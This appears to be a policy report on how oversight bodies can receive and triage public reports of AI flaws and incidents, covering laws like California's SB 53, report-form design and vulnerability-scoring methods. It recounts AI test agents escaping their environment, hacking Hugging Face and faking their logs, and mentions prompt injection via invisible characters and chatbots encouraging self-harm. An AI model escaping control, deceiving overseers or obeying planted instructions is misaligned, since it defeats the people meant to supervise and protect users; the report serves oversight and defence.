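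After receiving an alert, the Commission may use its powers over model providers, including demanding information, but it does not have to. Requiring a majority vote protects developers from alerts based on one member's pet concern and should make the AI Office take alerts seriously, but it also slows the process. This route suits a well-documented danger in a major model better than an urgent report or a flaw that affects a few hundred people. The panel is at least interested in the right subjects, having held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

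### National authorities in Europe

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach complain to a national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that checks the safety of ordinary products. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures, but Article 85 does not require it to investigate each one. RGPD's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* reproduces the text.

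Article 85 refers to any breach of the Act, which seems to include the rules for model providers. But Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce those rules, so a national authority that received the academic's evidence could do little except pass it on. Article 85 will be more useful to people who use products from smaller companies, though even they may have few breaches to report at first because the rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force.

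### California's portal

SB 53 does not require people to give their names when they send reports through the Cal OES portal. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts these reports from the state's public records law. It requires the portal to collect four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
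- whether it was associated with internal use of a model, meaning use inside the developer's own organisation

An outsider can usually supply the date and the description, but the other two items are harder because they require legal judgement or inside knowledge. The law defines only four categories of critical safety incident, and outsiders will rarely see enough to identify one.

| Category | Harm required | What an outsider might see |
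|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or alters or removes them | Death or bodily injury | The injury, but rarely the break-in |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm from a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying over $1 billion of property | The harm, but perhaps not the model's part in it |
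| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | The injury, but perhaps not the loss of control |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk | Usually nothing |

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrower still. The danger must come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. The law also covers only frontier models, using the same computing threshold as New York's law. The chatbot that gave the wrong dose still would not qualify, because a wrong answer is not a loss of control.

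The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a staff background paper for a hearing, simplifies the definition of reportable incidents to those that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. This leaves out deception, the only category that does not require harm, so a member of the public who relied on the summary would not know that deception can be reported.

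SB 53 gives outsiders one other channel. When developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a way for people to contact them, but the law does not require them to answer.

### The incident that fell below the threshold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to an article on the law's limits in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

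*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the incident with each part of the definition. Nobody had been hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. That category has several conditions, and an incident must meet all of them.

The agents might have deceived OpenAI, but when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably met this condition, since OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills and had not planned for an attack on a real company. They considered a materially greater catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in with limited losses is far less serious than mass injury or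 a billion dollars of damage.

Some of the missing evidence appeared at the end of August, after Snow had given the state's view, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This strengthens the case that they deceived OpenAI, though it does not settle whether catastrophic risk had increased. The researchers could investigate only because OpenAI let them, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. As Arnold and Llerena argue, "the purpose of incident reporting is to produce that information", so a law should not require people to have it before they report.

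Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but had little way of knowing whether a model had deceived its own developer. A public body that accepted any credible report of an attack by an AI agent could have started questioning developers during those five days.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the law's scope, telling Mission Local that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But in August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The proposal would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information.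 It would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and would not have required proof of deception.

Despite the threshold, California acted once the facts were public. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the attack. Two days after that report, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. These are proposals, so reporters must still use the definition in SB 53.

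The portal also has no category for an outsider who thinks a developer has broken the law without causing an incident. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A missing document is not a critical safety incident, so a group in this position has to write to the attorney general or go to the press.

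### Other American channels

New York's public channel opens in January 2027, but it won't help people whose reports fall outside the definition the state shares with California. According to Arnold and Llerena, Illinois uses the same definition in SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws as attempts to govern advanced AI through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

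The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires the attorney general to provide an online form for consumer complaints. A complaint can lead to a formal demand for information from the company. However, the Act mainly prohibits developing or using AI with the intention of causing certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully, so it usually won't cover a dangerous flaw that nobody intended.

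The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, though bills are before Congress. For now, reports to the federal government go to agencies with broader responsibilities. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive and unfair business practices, takes reports from anyone. It does not resolve individual cases, but it adds the reports to a database that other law-enforcement agencies can search. The FTC is a sensible choice for a user whose chatbot lacks the safety features its maker advertised, but it is less suitable for a researcher who has found a new way to make a model assist with a cyberattack.

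That researcher could try the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which puts people who find software vulnerabilities in touch with the companies that can fix them. It has already handled reports about AI, including one from an outside researcher who found a way around the safeguards of ChatGPT-4o, on which it published a note in January 2025. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity, also takes reports of vulnerabilities and works with CERT/CC. Both organisations are a good match for the report about invisible characters that carry hidden instructions, but a poor one for a report about a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because the chatbot can cause harm without anyone attacking it.

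### Britain and China

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has some of the strongest technical expertise of any public organisation in AI. It tests advanced models and often works with their developers. But it is not a regulator and cannot order a company to change a model. If a researcher contacts the institute, it might run further tests or talk to the developer, but the researcher would still need another authority to compel a fix.

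Article 18 of China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI gives users an explicit right to complain to the relevant authorities if they find that a service breaks the law or the measures. Article 15 requires providers to set up their own complaint channels. Users do not have to show that anyone was hurt, or that the model is above a certain size. The measures also restrict political content, so users can report forbidden opinions as well as dangerous behaviour. An oversight body elsewhere could adopt the same low threshold with a different list of offences.

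### Narrow or broad intake

One argument for a narrow threshold is that it would limit the workload. A new office that invites reports about every odd answer from a chatbot could end up as overloaded as NHTSA's single reader. Developers would also know exactly what they must report. Without a narrow definition, cautious companies might report every minor fault to avoid a penalty, while others would argue that the duty was too vague to enforce.

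The argument about clear duties applies mainly to developers, because they can be fined for missing a reportable incident. Members of the public have no duty to report anything, so they don't need a precise definition of what must be reported. SB 53 uses one definition for both groups, but California could keep a precise duty for developers and let the public report any flaw, hazard or incident.

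This would fit Arnold and Llerena's proposal for companies, under which laws can cover more kinds of event when each report takes little work, and keep narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. An outsider's report requires no work from the developer until an official decides to follow it up, so the categories for public reports can be the widest of all.

Workload is the more serious objection, but a first look at each report takes fairly little time. If it takes ten minutes, 10,000 reports a year would occupy about one full-time employee. At that rate, NHTSA would have needed about eight full-time employees in 2014, and it assigned half of one. Checking reports takes longer, but an office doesn't have to check every report it accepts. SB 53 leaves the review of public reports optional, so accepting more of them need not create a duty to investigate.

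A narrow threshold also leaves the first stage of triage to the reporter, who is the person least able to do it. The reporter has to decide whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an injury resulted from a loss of control. People who are unsure may not send a report, and an oversight body can't find these missing reports by rereading a sample of the ones it dismissed.

A body that accepts all reports can disappoint people if it has no power over most of what they report. The AI Office's complaints tool partly addresses this, because staff tell complainants when a case is outside their remit and can refer it elsewhere with the complainant's consent. A body that accepts everything would need to do this often and state on the form that most reports will not lead to an investigation. It would also hold more dangerous material, such as working instructions for getting around safeguards,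 and would have to store it securely.

The better arrangement seems to be broad intake from outsiders and a narrow legal duty to report for developers, provided the oversight body has enough staff to read what arrives. California has not yet settled the question. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years.

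## What a report form should ask for

An oversight body that accepts reports about any flaw, hazard or incident needs a form that helps its staff tell these apart. The most detailed evidence on designing one comes from the study behind FLARE-AI. For that study, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems from developers, security organisations and incident databases. They also gathered comments on early versions of their form from 49 experts at 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Several of the same researchers had already proposed a standard template for flaw reports, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025).

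### What existing forms collect

The table shows half of the systems in the survey. A range means that some questions appear only after certain answers.

| System | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information covered | Anonymous reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form | 4 | 7 | 11 | No |
| Anthropic's security form | 5 | 9–20 | 10 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 | Yes |
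| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | 13 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | 19 | No |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 | No |

Of the 12 forms, OpenAI's security form is the shortest and MITRE's is the longest. Longer forms don't always cover more kinds of information. The AI Incident Database's form has almost three times as many fields as OpenAI's but covers fewer kinds. Only the three systems marked "yes" allow anonymity.

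Longpre and colleagues identify five problems with the existing systems:

- Researchers often don't know which channels exist, or what will happen to a report after they send it.
- Each channel accepts different kinds of problem and sorts them into different categories.
- The forms collect different facts, and often omit ones that staff need.
- Recipients seldom share reports, so someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to fill in several forms.
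- Few systems explain what to do with evidence that is illegal to possess.

### Short forms and useful ones

In the consultation, security researchers warned that a complicated form with many required fields would discourage people from reporting. Developers, who receive the reports, wanted the model, its version, how the person accessed it, the person's location and steps to reproduce the problem. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

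Recipients also wanted to know whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to. A flaw already on social media needs attention sooner than one known only to the reporter, but only CERT/CC and Google ask about publication.

If a report lacks a fact, staff can usually write back and ask for it, but they can't write to someone who gave up halfway through a long form. This favours requiring very little at first and asking for more later.

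FLARE-AI has six required fields: an identifier for the reporter, the AI system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Contact details are optional, and people who don't know which system they used can choose "unknown". Those who want to give more detail can fill in up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the problem and plans to publish it.

The three opening questions, about harm, bad intent and child sexual abuse material, keep the form short for most people. Someone who answers that nobody could misuse the flaw never sees the questions about attackers. The form also reuses earlier answers, so choosing a product brings up links to the policies the behaviour may have broken.

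At the experts' suggestion, the researchers changed "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because the original seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong. They also split the rating of harm into separate ratings for individuals and society. A chatbot that flatters its users, for example, may do little harm to each of them but a great deal in total.

The finished report is machine-readable, so software can pick out each labelled fact without a person retyping it. An oversight body could then group reports about one model even if they name different products. The format would also avoid a failure like the one at NHTSA, where the analysis program could not open GM's newer Word files.

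Labels can still be wrong. The sample report in the FLARE-AI paper describes an attack that extracted part of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, but its field for the affected system lists only GPT-3.5-Turbo. A search of that field would miss both models, so staff also need to be able to search the description.

### What nobody has measured

Longpre and colleagues have not measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports, speeds up triage or improves coordination between recipients. They watched security researchers use early versions to report real flaws, and fixed what confused them. But these were specialists describing problems they already understood, so the sessions give little evidence of how the form would work for a frightened parent who has never heard the word "vulnerability".

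The experts also came mainly from North America and Europe, and the form does not format reports for regulators such as the European AI Office. An oversight body could adapt the open-source code, but it should record where people abandon the form. It could also give a random half of visitors a shorter version, then compare how many people finish each version and how many of their reports staff can use.

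### The OECD and Commission templates

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a framework of 29 criteria intended for reports from anyone. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, began with 88 criteria from four existing sources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 they considered essential.

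Seven of these are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, the severity of the harm, and the type of harm. The name and version of the system are optional, as are the date, the country, and the steps to reproduce the incident. A report could therefore meet every requirement and staff still wouldn't know which model to test.

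The framework is mainly meant to help governments compare incidents across countries, and this choice suits that purpose better than it suits an oversight body. Requiring supporting material would exclude someone who heard dangerous advice from a voice assistant and has no recording. Another question asks how the system relates to the incident, with answers such as "direct cause" and "contributing factor", and most users could only guess which applies. Perset and colleagues expect others to adapt the framework, for example by making more criteria mandatory, and the system's name should be the first one added.

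The European Commission has produced two templates for companies to report serious AI incidents. It published a draft for providers of high-risk systems in September 2025, and says in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) that the draft aims to align with the OECD's work. The accompanying guidance (European Commission, 2025) excludes incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk, which have their own template, published in November 2025 according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

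The template for general-purpose models follows the EU's code of practice, which requires nine items of information. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that seven belong in the first report:

- the start and end dates
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model
- the available evidence of the model's involvement
- the company's response
- any action the company recommends to the authorities

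The root cause analysis and any related patterns that the company found while monitoring the model, such as near misses, can come later.

Outsiders cannot supply a root cause, but they often know more than the company about the harm and the events around it. If the public form used the same headings as the company's form for those items, staff could see where the user's account differs from the company's.

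The staged approach would also work for outsiders, who should be able to report what they know at first and record what is missing, as companies do. act legal notes that the template has no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. A public form could avoid this gap by giving each report a reference number, so that later evidence is added to the original report instead of being treated as a new case.

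### Reports about AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. A report about a chatbot can often quote one question and one answer. But if an agent deletes a company's files, the cause may be a web page with hidden instructions that the agent read many steps earlier.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list 17 kinds of record that would help explain a security incident involving an agent. The records include each tool the agent used, what it sent to the tool and what came back, what data it read and changed, and which person or other agent gave it the task. The list separates what an agent could do from what it did, because an agent with permission to work alone may still have waited for someone's approval.

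The company running the agent holds most of these records. Users can usually report their instructions, the accounts and tools they connected, the actions they approved and what changed afterwards. A victim may know even less. Hugging Face, for example, could examine what OpenAI's agents had done on its own systems, but could not see the instructions the agents were following.

A public form should therefore ask for the few facts that outsiders have, plus the time and any session identifier, a code the company can use to find its own records. Staff can then request the rest, but they may need to hurry because the company may delete its logs. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months, which may be too short if an attacker plants instructions gradually. Companies that sign the code of practice must keep the information they gather about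 a serious incident for at least five years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, but this does not help if they deleted the logs before anyone noticed the incident.

One of the 17 items, authentication tokens, does not belong on a public form. These are digital keys that let an agent use an account, and anyone who gets a working one may be able to use the account too. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish between evidence a company should log and evidence it should disclose, and leave open which records should be mandatory. The form should tell reporters to remove tokens and passwords before they send anything.

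### Evidence that is illegal or dangerous to hold

The law against possessing sexual images of children may cover AI-generated images, and it may apply to the staff who open a report as well as the person who sends it. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database had guidance about this on its form, though Google directs people to a separate channel for illegal content.

Child-safety organisations recommended splitting such reports in two, whereas FLARE-AI stops them altogether. The reporter would take the prompts and images to a specialist organisation, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, and submit a second report without that material through the ordinary form.

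An oversight body should accept reports about illegal images but leave the images themselves to a specialist organisation, because if it turns away every such report it may never learn which models produce the images. It needs only the model's name, the date and the specialist organisation's reference number. Some experts would also remove the form's free-text boxes, since a detailed description might itself be illegal.

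The question about abuse material must come before any text box or upload button. The warning should also appear if a reporter later chooses a related category, such as harm to children. Reporters should not generate more images to strengthen their case, because that may also be a crime.

Reports that a model gave instructions for making weapons need a different procedure, since the main danger is that the wrong person reads the instructions. A report may also contain the prompt that got past the model's safeguards, which others could use to obtain more instructions. The form should ask for the model, the general type of weapon and the number of attempts that succeeded. It should tell the reporter not to send anything else until a specialist arranges an encrypted transfer. The first person to read the form will not be able to judge whether the instructions would work, but can still decide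 who should see them.

Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally. An oversight body has to keep records, so it should limit who can open the dangerous parts of a report and log each time someone does.

The most common of these problems is that a report contains someone else's private conversation, because many reports will come from relatives, friends or teachers. The form should ask whose conversation it is and whether that person has agreed to share it. A short excerpt and a session identifier are often enough, since the company can find the rest. The identifier may also reveal to the company who complained, so staff should ask the person who reported it before passing it on.

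Sidhu and colleagues note that concerns about re-identification remain even when organisations replace names with codes or combine records. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standardised reports should avoid narrative text and use broad categories that each contain many cases. That rule would suit published data but not the body's own files. At NHTSA, the driver accurately described a knee hitting the keys, but contractors chose the wrong category for it. Staff should keep the narrative in a restricted file and publish only the categories.

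A report can also contain an attack on its reader. If the body uses an AI model to summarise its mail, a report about invisible characters may include instructions to that model written in those characters. Staff should process such reports with software that cannot send messages or open other reports.

### From a vague message to a usable report

Suppose a woman sends an oversight body this message: "A chatbot told my brother to hurt himself. Someone needs to look into it." The body does not know which chatbot she means, when this happened or whether her brother is safe. It can do little except file the message and reply.

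The reply should begin with emergency and crisis-line numbers and a statement that the body is not an emergency service. Five questions can follow.

| Question | Her answer | What the body can now do |
|---|---|---|
| Is he safe, and was he hurt? | He is safe at home, but he hurt himself that night and spent two days in hospital. | Handle the report as a possible incident instead of a hazard |
| Which app did he use, and where was he? | A companion app, in Ireland. Its settings page names the model but not the version. | Find the right authority, contact both companies and search for similar reports |
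| When was it, and does he still have the conversation? | About 11 pm on 9 November. He saved it and is willing to share it. | Read what the chatbot wrote, and ask the companies to preserve their logs and identify the version |
| What happened earlier in the conversation? | For the first hour the chatbot kept giving him a helpline number. Then it stopped, and agreed that he should hurt himself. | Test the chatbot in long conversations |
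| Has either of you told anyone else? | He used the app's report button on 12 November and got an automatic reply. | Ask the app's maker what it did with his report |

The file can now record that a companion app running on a named model stopped offering a helpline after about an hour and encouraged a user to hurt himself, and that he then needed hospital treatment. The hospital stay makes the case more serious and gives investigators a record to check, with his permission, though it does not prove that the chatbot caused the injury.

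The answer about the earlier conversation matters most to the check. Without it, a tester might type a single worrying sentence, see the helpline number and conclude that the app was safe. The date matters almost as much, because the companies may have changed the model since 9 November, and their logs may be the only way to tell which version he used.

The questions don't ask the sister to rate the severity, identify the cause or choose a legal category. Staff can do that, and they should keep her original words in case they get it wrong. They should send all the questions together, with the safety question first, since she may reply only once.

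If she had left no contact details, the body could not have asked her anything. The form should therefore show anonymous reporters these questions before they submit, and let them skip any they cannot answer.

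## How to rank reports by urgency

Even when a report is complete, staff must decide how soon a specialist should look at it. Software security teams have the same problem, because researchers disclose far more vulnerabilities than any organisation can fix at once. Two of their methods are especially relevant to an oversight body. CVSS scores each vulnerability by severity, while an analyst using SSVC answers a few questions to reach a recommended action.

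### CVSS and its formula

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes the scores. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a score below 4 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or more is critical.

Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the formula for version 3.1, the most widely accepted version. The analyst answers eight questions:

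- Attack vector: can someone attack over the internet, or only from nearby or with physical access?
- Attack complexity: does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control?
- Privileges required: does the attacker need an account, and how powerful a one?
- User interaction: does the victim have to do something, such as open a page?
- Scope: can the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component?
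- Confidentiality, integrity and availability: how much information could leak, how much could the attacker alter, and how badly could the service suffer? (three separate questions)

Each answer except scope has a numerical weight. If the damage stays within the component, the calculation is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

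The score is the sum of exploitability and impact, up to a maximum of 10. Suppose invisible characters on a web page let an attacker read a user's private emails through a chatbot and make small changes to them. The attack works over the internet (0.85), is simple (0.77) and needs no account (0.85), but the victim has to open the page (0.62). These values give an exploitability of 2.8. A high loss of confidentiality (0.56) and a low loss of integrity (0.22) give an impact of 4.2. The total rounds up to 7.1, which is high.

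A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine would score zero. No information leaks, nobody tampers with data and the service keeps running, so the impact is zero, and the scoring formula sets the whole score to zero when the impact is zero.

### Why severity scores are a poor guide to priority

NVD warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". A severe flaw that nobody is exploiting may be less urgent than a moderate one that criminals are using today. NVD publishes only the base score, which leaves out what attackers are currently doing and how much a particular organisation depends on the affected system. CVSS has optional metrics for both, but each organisation has to fill them in itself.

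Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021) also argue in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* that nobody has properly justified the CVSS formula and that its scores are less precise than they look. CVSS has a stated margin of error of half a point, so a flaw that scores 8.9 has about a 40% chance of belonging in the critical band. Spring and colleagues were promoting SSVC as an alternative, but others have found similar problems with CVSS. Hellsten and colleagues cite a survey of 196 professional users whose ratings differed from each other's and from their own earlier ratings of the same flaw.

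Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, applied four scoring systems to 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities from 2024. Only five flaws made the top 100 in all four systems. When they divided the CVSS scale into ten equal bands, they found more than half of the flaws in the top three, which gives a busy team little idea of where to start. CVSS did tend to give high scores to flaws that attackers later used, but it gave high scores to many other flaws too.

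If a company announces a vulnerability without giving any details, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) assumes the worst and scores it 10.0, the maximum. This rule would be a particular problem for a public portal, because it would put the vaguest complaints at the top of the queue.

### SSVC and its four outcomes

Carnegie Mellon University created Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) with CISA in 2019. It is a decision tree, and organisations can use different versions. CISA's SSVC page lists the five inputs to its version, and CISA (2022), a guide for analysts, defines the possible values for each.

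| Input | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | None; a public demonstration exists; attackers are using it |
| Technical impact | Partial or total control of the component |
| Automatable | No or yes |
| Mission prevalence: how far essential services rely on the component | Minimal, support or essential |
| Public well-being | Minimal, material or irreversible harm |

Analysts combine the last two answers into a single rating of low, medium or high. That leaves 36 possible combinations, each leading to one of four outcomes.

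| Outcome | What it means | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Track | No action now; fix on the normal schedule | 18 |
| Track* | Fix on the normal schedule, but watch for changes | 4 |
| Attend | Involve supervisors; fix sooner than normal | 10 |
| Act | Involve supervisors and senior leaders; fix as soon as possible | 4 |

Suppose an essential public service uses the chatbot that obeys invisible characters, and a researcher has published a demonstration of the attack. An attacker would gain only partial control and could not fully automate the attack, because a victim has to open the page. The outcome is Track*. If criminals start using the method, the outcome becomes Attend. A manager can see which answer produced the result and which new fact would change it, which would not be obvious from a score of 7.1.

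Using a decision tree may not make analysts agree more often. Spring and colleagues had six analysts assess nine vulnerabilities with an early version of SSVC. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.81 for whether attackers were using the flaw but only 0.12 for its effect on safety. For the final recommendations, it was 0.23 or 0.30, depending on whether the analysts took the role of the software's supplier or of an organisation using it. Five of the six analysts had helped write the method, so outsiders might agree even less. The team later clarified the definitions but did not repeat the test.

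### What has to change for AI models

Both systems assume an attacker, but an AI model can hurt people who are using it as its developer intended. In CISA's tree, all four combinations that lead to Act require evidence that attackers are using the flaw. That requirement is sensible for sorting thousands of routine software flaws, but it would be reckless to wait for such evidence when a model can help someone build a weapon. It would also keep the wrong-dose chatbot out of Act, because nobody is attacking it. An AI version should count evidence of harm from any cause and allow the most dangerous reports to get the highest rank before anyone is hurt.

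An AI system may also misbehave only some of the time. CISA's analysts can rate a flaw's technical impact as partial if an attack rarely gives total control and the attacker can't make enough attempts to overcome the odds. But people can usually retry a chatbot as often as they like. A prompt that gets past a safeguard once in 20 attempts on average has about a 95% chance of working at least once in 60. Rare failures matter for ordinary users too. If a model has 10 million medical conversations a day and gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000, it gives about 100 dangerous answers a day. Staff should therefore not lower a report's priority because one quick test didn't reproduce the problem.

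Many products may share one flaw. CERT/CC's own triage tree, which Spring and colleagues also describe, includes a question about whether one or several suppliers are responsible. An AI oversight body also needs to identify the model behind the reported product, if it can, and count the people who use any product built on that model.

Harm spread thinly is the hardest to rank. How to count harm from one model across many people is an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues. CISA's definitions treat psychological harm as material only if it affects whole populations, so one person's breakdown would count as minimal. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has the opposite weakness. It rates incidents individually and, as MIT acknowledges, does not capture harm that builds up over many of them. An oversight body can avoid both problems by asking separately how badly the behaviour could hurt one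 person and how many people it could reach.

### Whether people agree about severity

MIT's tracker uses an AI model to rate 13 types of harm on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of the original ten types, in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31 on weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. MIT calls this "fair", but it would be a weak basis for ranking reports by urgency.

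*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) also found poor agreement among three experts who rated AI responses about mental health. Only about 19% of the variation in their severity ratings reflected real differences between the responses. The rest came from disagreement and measurement error. The experts disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes, apparently because they had different clinical views, so clearer instructions may not help much.

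Raters did much better in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a study of threats to a payment system for AI agents. Eight people used AIVSS, a scoring system that adds ten factors about AI agents to CVSS. Pairs of raters reached the same severity band about 92% of the time. They had practised on two examples, and they answered detailed questions about each threat instead of choosing a band themselves. The figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, so it would look high if most threats belonged in the same band.

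*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, found acceptable agreement among coders on the type of harm but only moderate agreement on which incidents to flag as worst cases.

These studies use different statistics, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But the pattern resembles that in the SSVC pilot, where analysts agreed about what attackers were doing and disagreed about the effect on people. Questions about observable facts are therefore likely to work better than questions about severity. For example, staff could record whether someone needed hospital treatment instead of whether the harm was "significant". An older scale on the AI Incident Database partly does this by classing harm as severe if a small number of people were, or almost were, gravely injured or killed.

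A severity scale can also be too coarse to rank reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that 96% of the self-driving vehicle incidents it studied were negligible or minor, so ranking by severity alone would leave nearly all of them tied.

### An illustrative decision tree

The tree below is an illustration that nobody has tested, and its thresholds and response times are only examples. It uses five inputs:

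- Severity: the worst harm that could plausibly follow if the report is true.
- Present harm: whether the behaviour is hurting someone or putting them in danger now.
- Reach: whether it could affect more than 10,000 people, counting every product built on the model.
- Ease of repetition: whether someone without special skills could reproduce it within 20 attempts.
- Public knowledge: whether anyone has published the method.

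| Severity | Next question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many deaths | Is there present harm, easy repetition or a public method? | Immediate | Prompt |
| Death of, or serious harm to, one or a few people | Is there present harm? | Immediate | Ask the question in the next row |
| The same, but without present harm | Is there wide reach, easy repetition or a public method? | Prompt | Routine |
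| Anything less | Is there wide reach, together with present harm or easy repetition? | Routine | Record |

"Immediate" means a named person starts work within four hours, including at weekends. "Prompt" allows two working days and "routine" allows ten. Staff file reports marked "record" without following them up individually, and search these files monthly for similar cases.

A report is more urgent for an oversight body if the flaw is already public, because more people may be able to misuse it. CERT/CC, by contrast, usually declines such reports because it has less to contribute once a flaw is public.

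Here is how the tree would rank three invented reports.

| Report | Outcome | Response time | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives credible help with a biological weapon | Immediate | 4 hours | Head of triage, with a biosecurity specialist |
| A chatbot worsens one user's delusions | Immediate | Safety advice at once; review within 4 hours | Duty officer, with a mental health clinician |
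| A chatbot gives a rude answer | Record | Automatic acknowledgement; monthly search | Intake officer |

In the first case, a virologist reports that a popular model gave her useful help towards a weapon in six of ten attempts, using a request that took no special skill to write. She has not published the finding, and nobody has been hurt. The flaw could lead to many deaths and is easy to reproduce, which is enough to make the report immediate. CISA's decision tree could rank it no higher than Attend, because there is no evidence that anyone has used the flaw.

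The second report comes from a woman whose husband believes the neighbours are poisoning him. A chatbot has agreed with him for three weeks, and he has stopped taking his medication and threatened to confront the neighbours. The duty officer should reply with emergency contacts before anyone investigates the model. Experts can agree that he has stopped his medication and made a threat, even if they disagree about how severe the chatbot's answers were. If he were safe in hospital, the report would move from immediate to prompt, but no lower, because the same chatbot could affect many other people.

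In the third case, a chatbot called a user stupid, and the user could not get it to happen again. The harm is slight and hard to repeat, so staff record the report. They would look at it again if they found hundreds of similar reports.

Reporters often won't be able to answer all five questions. CISA's tree has no "unknown" option, so analysts choose the most reasonable answer based on past events. A new AI oversight body will have few past events to use. It could assume the worse answer when many deaths are possible and the more likely answer otherwise, then rank the report again when it learns more. CISA recommends dating answers about exploitation because they change. An AI body should date all its answers, since a developer may update the model or someone may publish the method.

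People who know the decision tree could exaggerate to get a faster response. That would waste a few hours of a specialist's time but would not commit the oversight body to act against a developer. A more serious risk is that staff interpret the tree's questions differently. Before the body adopts a tree, two staff members should separately rank the same 100 reports, compare their answers and rewrite any question on which they often disagree.

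### The arithmetic of screening

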